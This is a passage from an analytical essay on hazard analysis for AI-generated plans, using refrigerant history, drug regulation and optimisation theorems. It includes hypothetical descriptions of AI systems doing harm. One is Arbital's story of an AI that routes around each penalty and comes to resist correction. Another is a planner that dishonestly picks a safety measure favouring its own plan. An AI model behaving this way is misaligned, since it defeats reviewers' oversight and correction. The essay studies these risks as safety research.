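The analysis includes this problem among its loss scenarios. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to draft about 250 scenarios, and a separate instance of it to group them into general types. In one type, a supervisor observes the AI's behaviour accurately, but the actual harm is of a kind the supervisor doesn't count as a threat. In another, the supervisor gets accurate information but lacks the expertise to see that anything is wrong. Both types fit the people reviewing the coating well. The obvious remedies, a fuller list of harms and a better-informed supervisor, require knowledge that nobody has in this example.

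### Analyses that take the hazards as given

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) set out to classify the ways people could lose control of an AI system. They produced a table of causes that safety engineers can use as prompts in the later steps of an STPA. The table's entry for the hazard is a placeholder, "System safety constraint X not met", and engineers have to work out what X is for their own system.

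A placeholder makes sense in a table meant for many systems, but inverting this one only gives "constraint X must be met", which is circular, so the content of X has to come from another source.

Barrett and colleagues demonstrate the table with an imagined intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' messages and flag bomb plots. They consider one loss, a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and one hazard, an unidentified bombing threat, both of which can be listed without new science.

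One of their scenarios is nevertheless relevant to a planner that knows more than its reviewers. An agent comes to rely on patterns that reveal bomb plots better than the search terms its supervisors chose. When the supervisors notice unflagged messages that contain their terms, they correct the agent, which makes a missed plot more likely. The rule about search terms fails because the agent understands plots better than the people who wrote it, but missing a threat is still the right hazard to worry about. This suggests that constraints on outcomes can hold up better than constraints on methods when the agent understands more than its supervisors, although the example is invented and its supervisors already know which outcome to fear.

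Barrett and colleagues write that it is an open question whether the framework can be applied to AI systems at or beyond human level, and that there is no evidence so far. In its favour, they point out that analysts have already applied STPA to organisations, where a chief executive controls thousands of people who together know far more than the executive does. The comparison is less encouraging for an unfamiliar field, because somebody in a chemical company usually knows the chemistry, and even that did not prevent the accident at Moerdijk.

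*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error from rewards. The analyst still starts by listing losses and hazards, as in ordinary STPA. Experiments then replace part of the later analysis, because such a system has no readable control logic.

The demonstration of the method uses a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. The four losses are death or injury, property damage, damage to the drone, and mission failure. The three hazards are the drone coming too close to an obstacle, failing to reach its destination, and failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. The operating requirements set the minimum distance from obstacles at 0.25 metres, so the analysts did not have to work it out.

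The team then tested how well the trained drone got around a tree as the wind increased. Without wind, it succeeded in every trial, though it sometimes flew closer than the minimum distance. Its success rate was 95% in wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. With three trees and no wind, the rate was 90%. The team used these results to propose limits on where the drone should fly and changes to its training.

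Senczyszyn and colleagues describe the method as a way to discover unknown hazards. In STPA's terms, the drone tests discovered loss scenarios, because hitting a tree was on the list from the start and wind is a reason it could happen. The tests also ran in a simulator, which contains only the physics its programmers put in. A simulator can reveal unnoticed consequences of the known laws (f in the earlier notation), but it can't reveal that f is wrong. A simulated water pipe would never produce the unknown poison. The researchers acknowledge part of this limitation, writing that real flights may reveal loss scenarios that the simulation cannot capture.

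### The risk domains in companies' safety frameworks

AI companies keep another kind of hazard list in their frontier safety frameworks, which are their policies for identifying and managing catastrophic risks. Most frameworks cover two to four risk domains. The usual ones are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each domain works like a broad entry on a hazard list because it determines what the company tests for and where it promises safeguards.

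The domains of weapons and cyberattacks, unlike H-4, concern what an AI system's output could do in the outside world. Meta's framework works down from catastrophic outcomes, much as STPA does. For each outcome, it describes a scenario that would produce it and lists capabilities that would make the scenario possible. One of the outcomes is the automated takeover of a large company's well-protected computer network. Meta could write that scenario because security experts have long experience of how attackers break into networks.

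Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Within each dimension, they gave more weight to the criteria they judged more important. A score of 0% means that a framework does not mention the matter, 10% means that it acknowledges the matter with almost no detail, and 100% means that it meets the highest possible standard.

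One criterion is whether the company commits to a process for identifying unknown risks, such as open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe a model without a fixed list of harms to look for. All 12 companies scored between 0% and 10%. Amazon and G42 indicate that red teaming may reveal new risks, and Nvidia says it may test for "emerging risks", but no company describes a deliberate search for new categories of risk. The best scores for covering known risks were 63% for OpenAI and 43% for Google DeepMind. The median score for risk identification overall was 16%.

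The companies' reasons for including and excluding risks would make it hard for an unfamiliar hazard to get on the list. Stelling and colleagues credit OpenAI and Meta with publishing criteria for inclusion, such as that a risk should be plausible and measurable. Requiring measurability is reasonable, since a company can't set a threshold for something it can't measure. But the poison from the pipe coating would not count as plausible or measurable until someone had discovered it. Cohere leaves out radiological risks, nuclear risks and risks from AI autonomy because it considers research on their likelihood still immature. In a new science all the research would be immature, so the same reasoning would exclude nearly every hazard.

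The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more in practice. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red teaming in research from 2022, but the evaluators counted only what appears in the frameworks. They scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic released a new one in February 2026. Even a high score would not show that a company's process works, because the evaluators checked only whether the framework commits the company to it.

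These documents are acquiring legal weight. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own. In the European Union, a company can show that it meets its duties under the AI Act by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires it to submit a framework that meets set criteria. The Code's definition of loss of control, as Barrett and colleagues quote it, refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Like H-4, this describes people's control over the model and would apply in any field. It would not cover the pipe coating, because the designers could shut the model down at any time.

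### Whether any list constrains the content of a plan

None of the four STPA analyses derives a constraint on what a plan may do in an unfamiliar field, and the companies' risk domains restrict content mainly where experts already understand the danger. None of the analysts attempted such a derivation, so its absence is not evidence that it is impossible.

Carlucci and colleagues could extend their analysis by moving the boundary outwards and counting deaths among the public as a loss. For the pipe coating, a hazard would then be that drinking water contains a harmful substance. Naming the substance would take specialist knowledge, as it did for the tile robot's waterproofing chemical, but nobody has that knowledge about the coating yet.

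Until someone supplies it, the constraints on oversight offer less protection than they appear to against plans that people carry out themselves. The constraint derived from H-8 ensures that the company can always shut the AI system down or roll it back, which helps if the danger comes from what the system is still doing. But shutting down the system that designed the coating would not make the pipes already in the ground any safer.

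## Hazards defined too narrowly

A plan can satisfy every safety constraint and still cause a loss through a state that nobody listed. For example, chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 to make refrigerators safer. These gases easily met the safety requirements of their time, but more than forty years passed before anyone realised that they could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation.

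### The hazard list for refrigerants around 1930

*(R)Evolution of Refrigerants* (McLinden and Huber, 2020) describes the gases that CFCs replaced. The first household refrigerators ran on sulfur dioxide, ammonia, methyl chloride or methyl formate. A leak could poison the household and, with some of these gases, start a fire. Standards were so low that a 1922 advertisement called propane the "odorless safety refrigerant" because it was not very toxic, even though it is flammable.

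General Motors owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, and GM's head of research, Charles Kettering, asked the chemist Thomas Midgley to find a better refrigerant. In his radio talk *Twice in a Lifetime*, Kettering recalled that the written specification called for a gas that was non-inflammable, non-toxic, non-irritating and not expensive. McLinden and Huber's version also includes chemical stability and a boiling point between 0 and −40 °C. The safety requirements work like STPA's constraints because each one inverts a known danger of the earlier refrigerants, though nobody called the specification a hazard list.

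Midgley and two colleagues then went through the periodic table systematically and discarded the elements whose compounds boiled at the wrong temperatures or tended to be unstable or toxic, which left eight. They noticed how flammability and toxicity changed from one element to the next, which led them to compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Commercial production of one of these, R-12, began in 1931.

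Safety tests put R-12 in the safest class of refrigerants. In the tests described in *Fluorocarbon Toxicity* (Clayton, 1967), Underwriters' Laboratories, a testing organisation, exposed groups of 12 guinea pigs to each refrigerant for up to two hours. Sulfur dioxide killed or seriously injured the animals within five minutes at a concentration of 0.5 to 1%, and ammonia did so within half an hour. R-12 caused no injury after two hours at 20%. Midgley had already given his own demonstration at a chemists' meeting in 1930, where he inhaled R-12 and put out a candle by breathing on it.

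The guinea pig tests imitated the short, heavy exposure that a householder, a repairman or a firefighter might get. When manufacturers began to use CFCs in cosmetics and food sprays, toxicologists added tests, such as feeding the compounds to rats. But the added tests covered only new ways for the substance to reach someone's body.

### Why nobody could have listed ozone loss

An analyst in 1930 would have needed two things to list ozone loss as a hazard: a variable for the amount of CFC high in the atmosphere, and a law connecting it to ozone. Molina and Rowland supplied that law in 1974 in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*. They warned that CFCs are so inert that they may stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years. Sunlight in the stratosphere breaks the molecules apart and releases chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone. Rowland (1987) explained that this breakdown is the only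 important process that removes the gases from the atmosphere, and that it sets off a long chain reaction.

The year before the warning, James Lovelock and colleagues reported that nearly all the R-12 ever produced was still in the atmosphere, along with nearly all of a related gas, R-11. They wrote that the presence of these compounds posed "no conceivable hazard". They had measured the right variable, but the law was missing from the chemistry they knew, so the result looked harmless.

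Without knowing anything about ozone, an analyst in 1930 could still have asked where the gas would go after it leaked. Nobody could have answered fully, but the safety record would then have included an open question as well as the passed tests.

The warning did not lead to quick agreement about the size of the danger. The United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, but companies kept using them as refrigerants. In 1982, the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued production of R-11 and R-12 at the 1977 rate would eventually destroy 5 to 7% of the world's ozone. In 1985, Joseph Farman and colleagues reported measurements of severe ozone loss over Antarctica, known as the "ozone hole". Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It at first called for halving production of five CFCs, and later amendments required a complete phase-out.

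Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020) write in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* that the threat to the ozone layer proved "far worse than forecast". So for eleven years scientists had identified the right hazard but underestimated it.

Not every unlisted hazard is unforeseeable. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case studies, found that some costly consequences of new technologies could not have been foreseen, but that in many other cases people clearly ignored early warnings. Heeding warnings would help in those cases, but it would have made no difference to CFCs in 1930.

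### Naming causes instead of hazards

Analysts can avoid some of this narrowness by leaving component-level causes out of the list of hazards. Leveson and Thomas warn that including them "will overly restrict the analysis", because it makes less obvious causes easy to overlook in the later steps. If analysts list one cause as a hazard, they search for the causes of that cause and miss other ways the same accident could happen.

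One example is a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. Airliners have thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow the aircraft after touchdown. The software keeps the reversers locked until it detects that the aircraft is on the ground. This aircraft touched down softly in a crosswind, so the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate and the reversers did not deploy. The pilots assumed the reversers would deploy and increased engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment.

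Suppose the analysts had listed the hazard as "thrust reverser breaks". Inverting it would give the constraint that the reverser must not break, which was apparently satisfied in the Moscow landing. The Handbook's hazard H-3, that an aircraft leaves the designated runway, covers the accident whatever the cause. It also gives the analysts a reason to ask how a working reverser, working software and competent pilots could together cause an aircraft to run off the end of a runway.

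The refrigerant specification had a similar fault, because "the refrigerant is toxic" describes a property of one component. A better wording would have been "the refrigeration system releases a substance that leads to injury". This covers ozone loss, which lets through more ultraviolet radiation and so injures people. With that wording, the 1974 warning would have counted as evidence of a hazard already on the list. But the warning would not have come any earlier, because the testers in 1931 would still have checked the causes of injury they knew about, and R-12 would still have passed.

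### What a strong planner adds

Midgley's team searched for refrigerants with slide rules and tables of boiling points. An AI planner could consider far more options and would be better at finding those that do best on the stated goal, which makes an omission from the hazard list more dangerous.

Suppose a river supplies 12 units of water a year. Let a be the water that goes to crops, b the water that goes to a town, and c the water that reaches a wetland downstream, so that

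a + b + c = 12

and none of the three can be negative. At the moment each gets 4. The planner has to get as much water to the crops as possible. The only hazard on the list is that the town runs short, which gives the constraint b ≥ 3, and nobody has listed the wetland.

The best plan under these rules is a = 9, b = 3 and c = 0. The planner takes all of the wetland's water and the town's spare unit, because any water above the limit could go to crops. A weaker planner might have found a way to move only one unit, which would have left the wetland with at least 3. The list has the same gap in both cases, but a planner that can move more water can do much more damage. The planner doesn't need a goal of harming the wetland to do this, because the wetland isn't part of its task.

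*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. In its model, people care about a set of attributes of the world but can give the AI system an objective that mentions only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources prevent the system from raising all of them indefinitely, and each attribute has a minimum value. If the optimisation settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum in that state.

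The proof is short. Suppose the system settled on a state in which some unmentioned attribute was above its minimum. It could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned one. The new state would be feasible and score higher, so the system could not have settled on the old one.

Reaching the minimum need not be a disaster. The wetland would survive any plan if a dam upstream physically guaranteed it 3 units. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore prove a second theorem, which gives conditions under which optimising any incomplete objective eventually brings the total value to people below where it started. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough.

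Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement because diversity is hard to measure and well-being is extremely hard.

Suppose the site starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16. As the system raises revenue and engagement at the expense of the other two, the total at first improves, reaching 20 when all four equal 5. If the system continues until diversity and well-being are at zero, revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the total is about 14.1, lower than at the start. Anyone who judged the objective by its early results would have thought it was working well.

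The theorems are a limited guide to reviewing a single plan. They describe where optimisation ends up if it continues for long enough, and a plan may stop well before that. They also concern a world in which improving one thing eventually makes something else worse, but some improvements can come before that point. If the canal to the fields leaked, for example, a planner could get more water to the crops by repairing it and leave the wetland alone. A reviewer should still expect these easy gains to run out sooner when the planner is very good at finding them.

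*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares designers of AI systems with people who draft contracts, who also struggle to translate what they want into terms that someone can implement. Contracts leave things out for several reasons, including the expense of thinking through and writing down every case. A drafter can address that by paying for a longer contract, but a reviewer who doesn't know that the wetland exists can't fix the omission by spending more time on the wording.

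### When the best plans are the most dangerous

An unlisted hazard can also be much more common among the best plans than among plans in general. Suppose a planner generates a million plans that satisfy every constraint, and 1,000 of them are harmful in a way nobody listed. Reviewers who studied 100 of the million at random would have only about a 10% chance of coming across a harmful one.

But the planner will not submit a plan at random. Suppose it submits one that scores very high on the goal. If 0.1% of the harmless plans score that high, there are 999 of them in this top group. If half of the harmful plans also score that high, there are 500 of those. A third of the top group is then harmful, even though every plan in it passed the same checks as the rest.

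Let H stand for a plan being harmful and T for its being in the top group. The general rule is that

odds of harm in the top group = odds of harm overall × P(T | H) / P(T | not H)

In the example, the overall odds of harm are 1 to 999. The ratio on the right is 0.5 divided by 0.001, or 500, so the odds of harm in the top group are about 1 to 2.

Everything depends on that ratio. If harmful plans are no more likely than harmless ones to score well, the ratio is 1 and the rate of harm stays at one in a thousand, however hard the planner searches. If harmful plans tend to score badly, the ratio is below 1 and picking the best plans makes harm less likely. Strong selection therefore raises the danger only if harm goes with whatever the planner is scored on. (The figure of one half is invented, and in a new field nobody would know the real one.)

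Harm can increase with a plan's score for several reasons. High-scoring plans may take a resource from something unlisted, as with the wetland. A plan may be cheap because it omits a precaution that nobody thought to require. Or the property that earns the high score may itself cause the harm, which is roughly what happened with refrigerants.

Clayton attributes the low toxicity of these compounds to the strong bond between carbon and fluorine, which makes them very stable. Midgley's search for a gas that would not poison people, burn or break down was therefore largely a search for an inert gas. Being inert also allows CFCs to last long enough to reach the stratosphere. Stricter toxicity tests might well have made the ozone damage worse by favouring even more stable compounds. A stable, non-toxic gas would not necessarily have caused this damage, however, because the damage also required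 chlorine, which some stable, non-toxic compounds do not contain.

How the planner was scored affects how likely it is to choose the hypothetical pipe coating that breaks down into an unknown poison. If it was scored on how well coatings kill bacteria, the highest-scoring coatings might well be more dangerous to people than average, because a substance that is toxic to one kind of cell may be toxic to another. There is less reason to expect this if it was scored on how well the coating sticks to the pipe. A reviewer can ask what makes a plan score so well, and whether the same property could do damage elsewhere, without knowing what the damage would be.

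### The nearest plan that a prohibition does not cover

Reviewers who discover a harmful plan naturally respond by prohibiting it. In the river example, they could require c ≥ 2, and the best plan would become a = 7, b = 3 and c = 2. This works because the constraint applies to the right variable and its limit keeps the wetland alive. If the reviewers had prohibited only the canal that drained the wetland, the planner could have proposed draining it with a pipe instead.

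Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, calls this problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". When a plan is prohibited, a planner tends to find the most similar plan that the prohibition does not cover. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives the example of an AI system whose goal is to make people happy. At first the system tells jokes and takes out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and add a penalty for giving people heroin.

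The system then considers cocaine, and after the programmers penalise every drug they can name, it starts researching a new one. When they prohibit it from administering any such drug, it plans to build a separate machine to do so, and later to pay people to do it or persuade the public to take heroin voluntarily. After each new rule, the behaviour looks acceptable until the system can consider a wider range of options. By the end, it can resist further changes, and it finds a way to alter people's brains directly. The story is invented and its programmers are unusually slow to learn, but the mechanism is plausible because each rule removes one plan while the goal still rewards whatever made that plan attractive.

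The entry gives conditions for the problem to recur:

- The AI system chooses plans by their consequences, or searches in some other way that could lead it to a similar plan when one is blocked.
- The field is too complicated for people to describe all the similar plans. In noughts and crosses, a rule against playing in the centre leaves no other square that works almost like the centre, and anyone can check this by going through the board.
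- People cannot state exactly what counts as a good outcome. In chess they can, because the rules define a win.

A plan in a new science probably meets the last two conditions, and a capable planner may well meet the first.

Paul, a commenter on the page, objects that nobody is likely to build a system that maximises something subject to a set of improvised penalties, because the design is obviously doomed. He expects sensible people to work on systems that do not maximise an explicit goal. The reply, which does not settle the disagreement, is that advanced systems will probably still search for the best option in a complicated space, even if their designers build them to choose actions that people would approve of.

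A review process can have the same effect without anyone designing it that way, even though Paul may be right about how people will design AI systems. Suppose a reviewer rejects a plan and explains why, and the planner submits the best plan that avoids the objection. If they repeat this until a plan passes, each rejection works like one of the programmers' penalties. The reviewer may approve the final plan because it is safe, or because they don't recognise its danger.

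People do something like this too. Arbital points out that when a government outlaws a profitable practice, businesses often switch to a similar one that barely complies. The refrigerant industry's response to the Montreal Protocol partly fits that pattern. The industry replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), closely related compounds that contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone. But HFCs trap heat, and a 2016 amendment to the Protocol called for an eventual 85% reduction in them.

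HFCs, the nearest permitted alternative to CFCs, also contributed to greenhouse warming, but they were much better than what they replaced. By McLinden and Huber's figures, the change from a CFC to an HFC in car air conditioning cut the refrigerant's warming effect from 10,200 to 1,300 times that of carbon dioxide. Researchers looking for replacements in 1987 had already written that a refrigerant should not contribute to greenhouse warming, but people accepted the warming effect of HFCs as low enough because replacing CFCs was urgent.

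### When the list can catch up with the planner

The history of refrigerants supports the optimistic reply that hazard lists improve with experience and that a planner will not necessarily seek out the gaps in them. The claim about the planner is true if higher-scoring plans do not tend to be more harmful, or if the planner stops at a plan that is good enough. It is also true if the planner cares about the wetland as much as the reviewers would if they knew about it, but then the planner's concern protects the wetland, and the reviewers' constraint on the town's water adds no protection.

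Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out the conditions under which a list of hazards can improve quickly enough, using a version of their model where people can revise the objective at regular intervals. In the worst case, the AI system might destroy a large amount of something the objective omits for a tiny gain, and the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately.

They get a better result by assuming that the system is efficient, meaning that it reduces an unmentioned attribute only when this pays for gains in the mentioned ones. At each review, people choose an objective that mentions the attributes they currently care about most, measured by how much value each adds for the resources it uses. As long as the world stays within some distance r of its present state, an improvement in the score is then a real improvement. If the system changes the world at a speed of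 at most v and people review it at intervals of length t, they can guarantee improvement when

v × t < r

The system must therefore not change the world too quickly compared with the time people take to react.

In the river example, suppose the wetland survives as long as it gets at least 2 units. If the planner cuts its supply by a further half unit each year and the reviewers measure it annually, they will see the supply at 3.5, 3 and 2.5 units before it reaches the limit, and have time to add the wetland to the list. If the planner takes all 4 units in the first year, the wetland will be gone by the time the reviewers first measure it.

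The guarantee also depends on the assumption that people can see the whole state of the world and know which attributes matter most to them at that moment, even though they can't mention them all at once. This assumption is harder to satisfy in an unfamiliar field. Reviewers who had never heard of the wetland would not measure it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the AI system must not hinder people's ability to change its objective.

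Ozone depletion was eventually added to the list of hazards for CFCs. Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, report that the combined effect of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the atmosphere peaked in 1993, and that models project the Antarctic ozone hole to disappear by about 2050. They calculate that by 2013 the Protocol had prevented much larger ozone losses, including a deep hole over the Arctic. But 2050 is almost 120 years after R-12 went into production, and correction was possible only because the ozone layer can recover.

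The decisive warning also came from theory, before anyone had observed the damage. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* (Guan, Santer and colleagues, 2026) uses climate simulations to estimate how early people could have detected the damage if they had had today's satellites from 1950. The first detectable loss would have come in 1957, in the upper stratosphere over the tropics, caused mainly by carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent that came into wide use before CFCs. The loss over Antarctica would have become detectable in 1976, about a decade before Farman and colleagues reported it.

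Monitoring after release would have helped only if people had measured the right thing in the right place. In the simulations, natural variation in total overhead ozone was at least twice as large as the human-caused loss at every latitude between 1950 and 1960. Even with perfect instruments, someone tracking that total would have had no reason to add ozone to the list of hazards. People had time to work out the chemistry because CFCs did not come into wide use until the 1950s, but they would have much less time if a planner could get a new substance into every home within a year.

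## Hazards defined too broadly

Reviewers who worry about unlisted hazards can define hazards more broadly, so that dangers nobody has thought of fall inside the definition. Suppose an AI system proposes spreading a new catalyst on the sea. The catalyst is a fine floating powder that speeds up the reaction by which seawater takes in carbon dioxide, so the plan would remove carbon dioxide from the air. The reviewers consider four ways to state the hazard:

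- "toxic to listed fish species"
- "sea chemistry is altered"
- "the sea is in an unsafe state"
- "the material persists or spreads after release stops"

The list of fish has the same weakness as the guinea pig tests of refrigerants, because a catalyst could be harmless to every listed species but kill the plankton they eat. The other three definitions don't depend on anyone having thought of plankton, but their breadth causes other problems.

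### Definitions that forbid the task

Seawater's chemistry changes when it absorbs carbon dioxide, so a rule against altering sea chemistry forbids the purpose of the plan along with its side effects. For the same reason, Leveson rejects a common definition of a hazard as anything that "has the potential to do harm". She objects that almost every state of a system has that potential, including an aircraft in normal flight, so she limits the term to states closer to the accident.

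STPA counts a state as a hazard if it leads to a loss in at least one environment under consideration, so its definition also becomes too broad if the analyst considers too many environments. Let Hₑ be the set of states that lead to a loss in one particular environment e. The hazards for a whole set of environments E are all of these sets put together:

H(E) = ⋃ Hₑ, over every e in E

It follows that if E₁ ⊆ E₂, then H(E₁) ⊆ H(E₂), so adding an environment can add hazards but never remove one. If, for every state, somebody can imagine an environment in which it leads to a loss, and E includes every imaginable environment, then H(E) = S, and every state of the system is a hazard. A plan can then use only the states that the analyst exempts because the task needs them, whether or not they are safe.

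In the earlier example of two approaching aircraft, the crews needed 20 seconds to react, which made any separation under 10 kilometres a hazard. If the analyst also considers crews who take a minute to react, the distance rises to 30 kilometres, and for crews who take ten minutes, to 300. If the analyst sets no limit on how long the crews might take, every separation counts as a hazard.

The set of permitted states can shrink quickly as environments are added. If each added environment makes 1% of the remaining states hazardous, the share still permitted after n environments is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% after 100 environments and less than 1% after 500. Hazards in real environments overlap, so the share would usually fall more slowly, but it could not rise.

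Aviation engineers can eventually stop adding environments because they have long experience of how crews behave. An analyst needs a reason to leave an environment out, such as evidence that it won't occur or won't matter. Even in a familiar field, that reason can stop being true. Leveson notes that designers may put a dangerous chemical plant far from any town, and people may then move closer over the years because they work there or because the land is cheap.

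Nobody has such reasons yet for the catalyst. It might drift into an oil spill, sink into cold water where it behaves differently, or encounter a bacterium that turns it into something else. A reviewer who can't rule these out will want to include them, and a more careful reviewer will include more of them. In an unfamiliar field, careful reviewers therefore tend towards a definition that forbids almost everything.

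### Circular definitions

Defining the hazard as "the sea is in an unsafe state" permits harmless changes, but it uses the word that the list of hazards is supposed to define. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to put "unsafe" in a hazard for this reason, and give "Aircraft experiences unsafe flight" as an example of the mistake. They also advise against "unintended" and "accidental". They report that some analysts who wrote hazards like "unsafe flight" struggled with the rest of the analysis and missed important cases. They recommend naming the condition that makes the state unsafe, such as an aircraft being uncontrolled or too close to another.

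A circular hazard, such as "the sea is in an unsafe state", makes the written list W equal to the true set of hazards H by definition, so the list omits nothing. But reviewers can't use it to find out whether any particular state is on the list. Inverting it gives the constraint that the sea must not be in an unsafe state. Any planner would agree to that, even one whose catalyst was about to kill the plankton.

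A word like "unsafe" does little harm in a hazard definition when people already know what it covers. One of Leveson's hazards for air traffic control is that an aircraft enters "an unsafe atmospheric region". She specifies icing conditions, windshear (a sudden change in the wind) and thunderstorm cells, so a controller with a weather report can tell which regions to avoid. The Handbook's example of a nuclear power plant releasing "dangerous materials" works because physicists and doctors know which materials are dangerous. Nobody could yet list the unsafe conditions for a sea containing the new catalyst.

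### Warnings about every plan

Reviewers must still decide whether to approve a plan when they can't apply their definition of a hazard. If a definition raises an alarm about every plan, reviewers learn nothing from the alarm. It is as likely for a harmless plan as for a harmful one, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds of harm don't change. To approve any plan, reviewers must override the alarm, and they may well start to do so by habit.

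Too many warnings about a hazard can become a hazard themselves. TCAS, an airborne collision avoidance system, warns pilots about nearby aircraft. One of the constraints Leveson lists for it is an acceptably low rate of unwanted alarms, so that they do not endanger the flight or add too much to the crew's work.

Reviewers might ask the AI planner what would make the sea unsafe. The planner could give a reasonable-sounding answer, such as that the sea is safe as long as its acidity stays within the recorded range. The reviewers may have no better standard, but they would then be checking the plan against the planner's own definition of the hazard. That definition could omit a danger the planner had not thought of, or the planner could dishonestly choose a measure on which its plan did well.

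### How drug trials give "unsafe" a meaning

Leveson's analysis of drug safety in the United States, which draws on work by her student Matthieu Couturier, uses the kind of wording that the Handbook later advised against. It starts from two losses: patients get a treatment that damages their health, or they do not get one they need. Its three hazards are that "The public is exposed to an unsafe drug", that people take drugs unsafely, and that patients do not get an effective treatment they require.

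The analysis then breaks the first hazard down into more specific problems. A company may release a drug with a label that misstates the conditions for safe use. People may discover that an approved drug is unsafe but fail to withdraw it or respond in another way. Patients may face unacceptable risks during clinical trials. These versions still contain words like "safe" and "unacceptable", and much of their content comes from the procedures that the analysis requires. Companies must test drugs effectively. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve them through a process that others can reproduce, and an independent board must review new evidence of risk. After approval, companies must run long-term studies to find effects that are slow to appear or that occur in groups the original trials left out.

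A drug trial can give "unsafe" a definite meaning by comparing people who take the drug with people who don't. If more of those who take it have heart attacks, the testers have found a harm, even if they don't know how the drug causes it. Trials can therefore detect some hazards that nobody has listed.

The hazard was defined too broadly in the case of Vioxx, a Merck painkiller that the FDA approved in May 1999. Merck ran a trial called VIGOR to show that Vioxx caused fewer digestive problems than an older painkiller, naproxen. The trial showed this, but it also found that patients on Vioxx had twice the risk of cardiovascular problems. The hazard "an unsafe drug" had covered heart attacks from the start, whereas the chemists who specified a new refrigerant around 1930 had no requirement that covered ozone.

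The finding did not show whether Vioxx harmed the heart or naproxen protected it. Merck argued that naproxen was protective and Vioxx was harmless to the heart. A trial comparing Vioxx with a placebo could have decided between the two explanations, but the FDA never ordered one. In 2001, Merck began a placebo trial to find out whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel. After 18 months of use, patients on Vioxx had nearly twice the risk of a heart attack or stroke. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. A study by an FDA scientist linked Vioxx to more than 27,000 heart attacks or deaths.

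The reviewers also depended heavily on the company they were reviewing. Merck ran the trials, and its published results from VIGOR included only 17 of the 20 heart attacks among patients on Vioxx. Drug company fees supplied more than half of the FDA drug centre's funding in 2004, and Leveson reports that some scientists and regulators feared these fees had shifted the agency's priorities towards the companies. A good procedure can make a vague hazard specific, but someone still has to choose the right comparison and report it honestly.

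Reviewers of the catalyst would find this procedure harder to use. Drug testers have thousands of patients, can give half of them a placebo, and can recognize a heart attack. There is only one connected ocean, so reviewers would have no untreated ocean to compare it with, and scientists have no equally clear signs of harm to it.

### When refusing a plan also causes losses

Leveson points out that doing nothing, such as not launching a missile, is usually safe with technical systems, but a patient who doesn't get a drug may die of the disease. Preventing the third hazard in her analysis, that patients do not get an effective treatment, can therefore conflict with preventing the first. The third hazard can occur because nobody develops the drug, because regulators refuse or delay it, because patients can't afford it, or because doctors don't prescribe it. If regulators treated every drug that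 could harm anyone in any circumstances as unsafe, they would prevent the first hazard by guaranteeing the third. Leveson accepts that a real system may not be able to satisfy all its requirements at once, and aims to satisfy them as far as possible and improve over time.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a more general version of this point in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He criticises a strong form of the precautionary principle, which requires regulation whenever an activity might endanger health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative. But regulation might also endanger these, for example by keeping a useful drug off the market. The principle then forbids both regulating and not regulating, so it gives no guidance. Sunstein thinks it appears to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

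The philosopher Daniel Steel argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that a usable version of the principle must specify how severe a harm is, how strong the evidence for it must be, and what precaution to take. It must also be consistent, so that it doesn't forbid the same precaution it recommends. These requirements answer the charge of paralysis, but somebody has to choose the threshold for severity and the standard of evidence, and those choices narrow the principle.

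This choice is awkward in the case of the catalyst. Refusing the plan leaves carbon dioxide in the air, and climate scientists know a good deal about the damage it does, while the damage from the catalyst is so far speculative. If the reviewers require strong evidence of harm, only the harm from refusing counts, and they should approve the plan. If speculative harm is enough, both options count as harmful, and they should neither approve nor refuse the plan.

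A better reason for caution is that the two mistakes may not be equally easy to correct. Reviewers who refuse the plan this year can approve it next year, at the cost of some extra warming. Reviewers who approve it may be unable to get the powder back. (Delay is not always so cheap. A patient who dies while regulators study a drug gains nothing from its later approval.)

### Measuring change without naming harms

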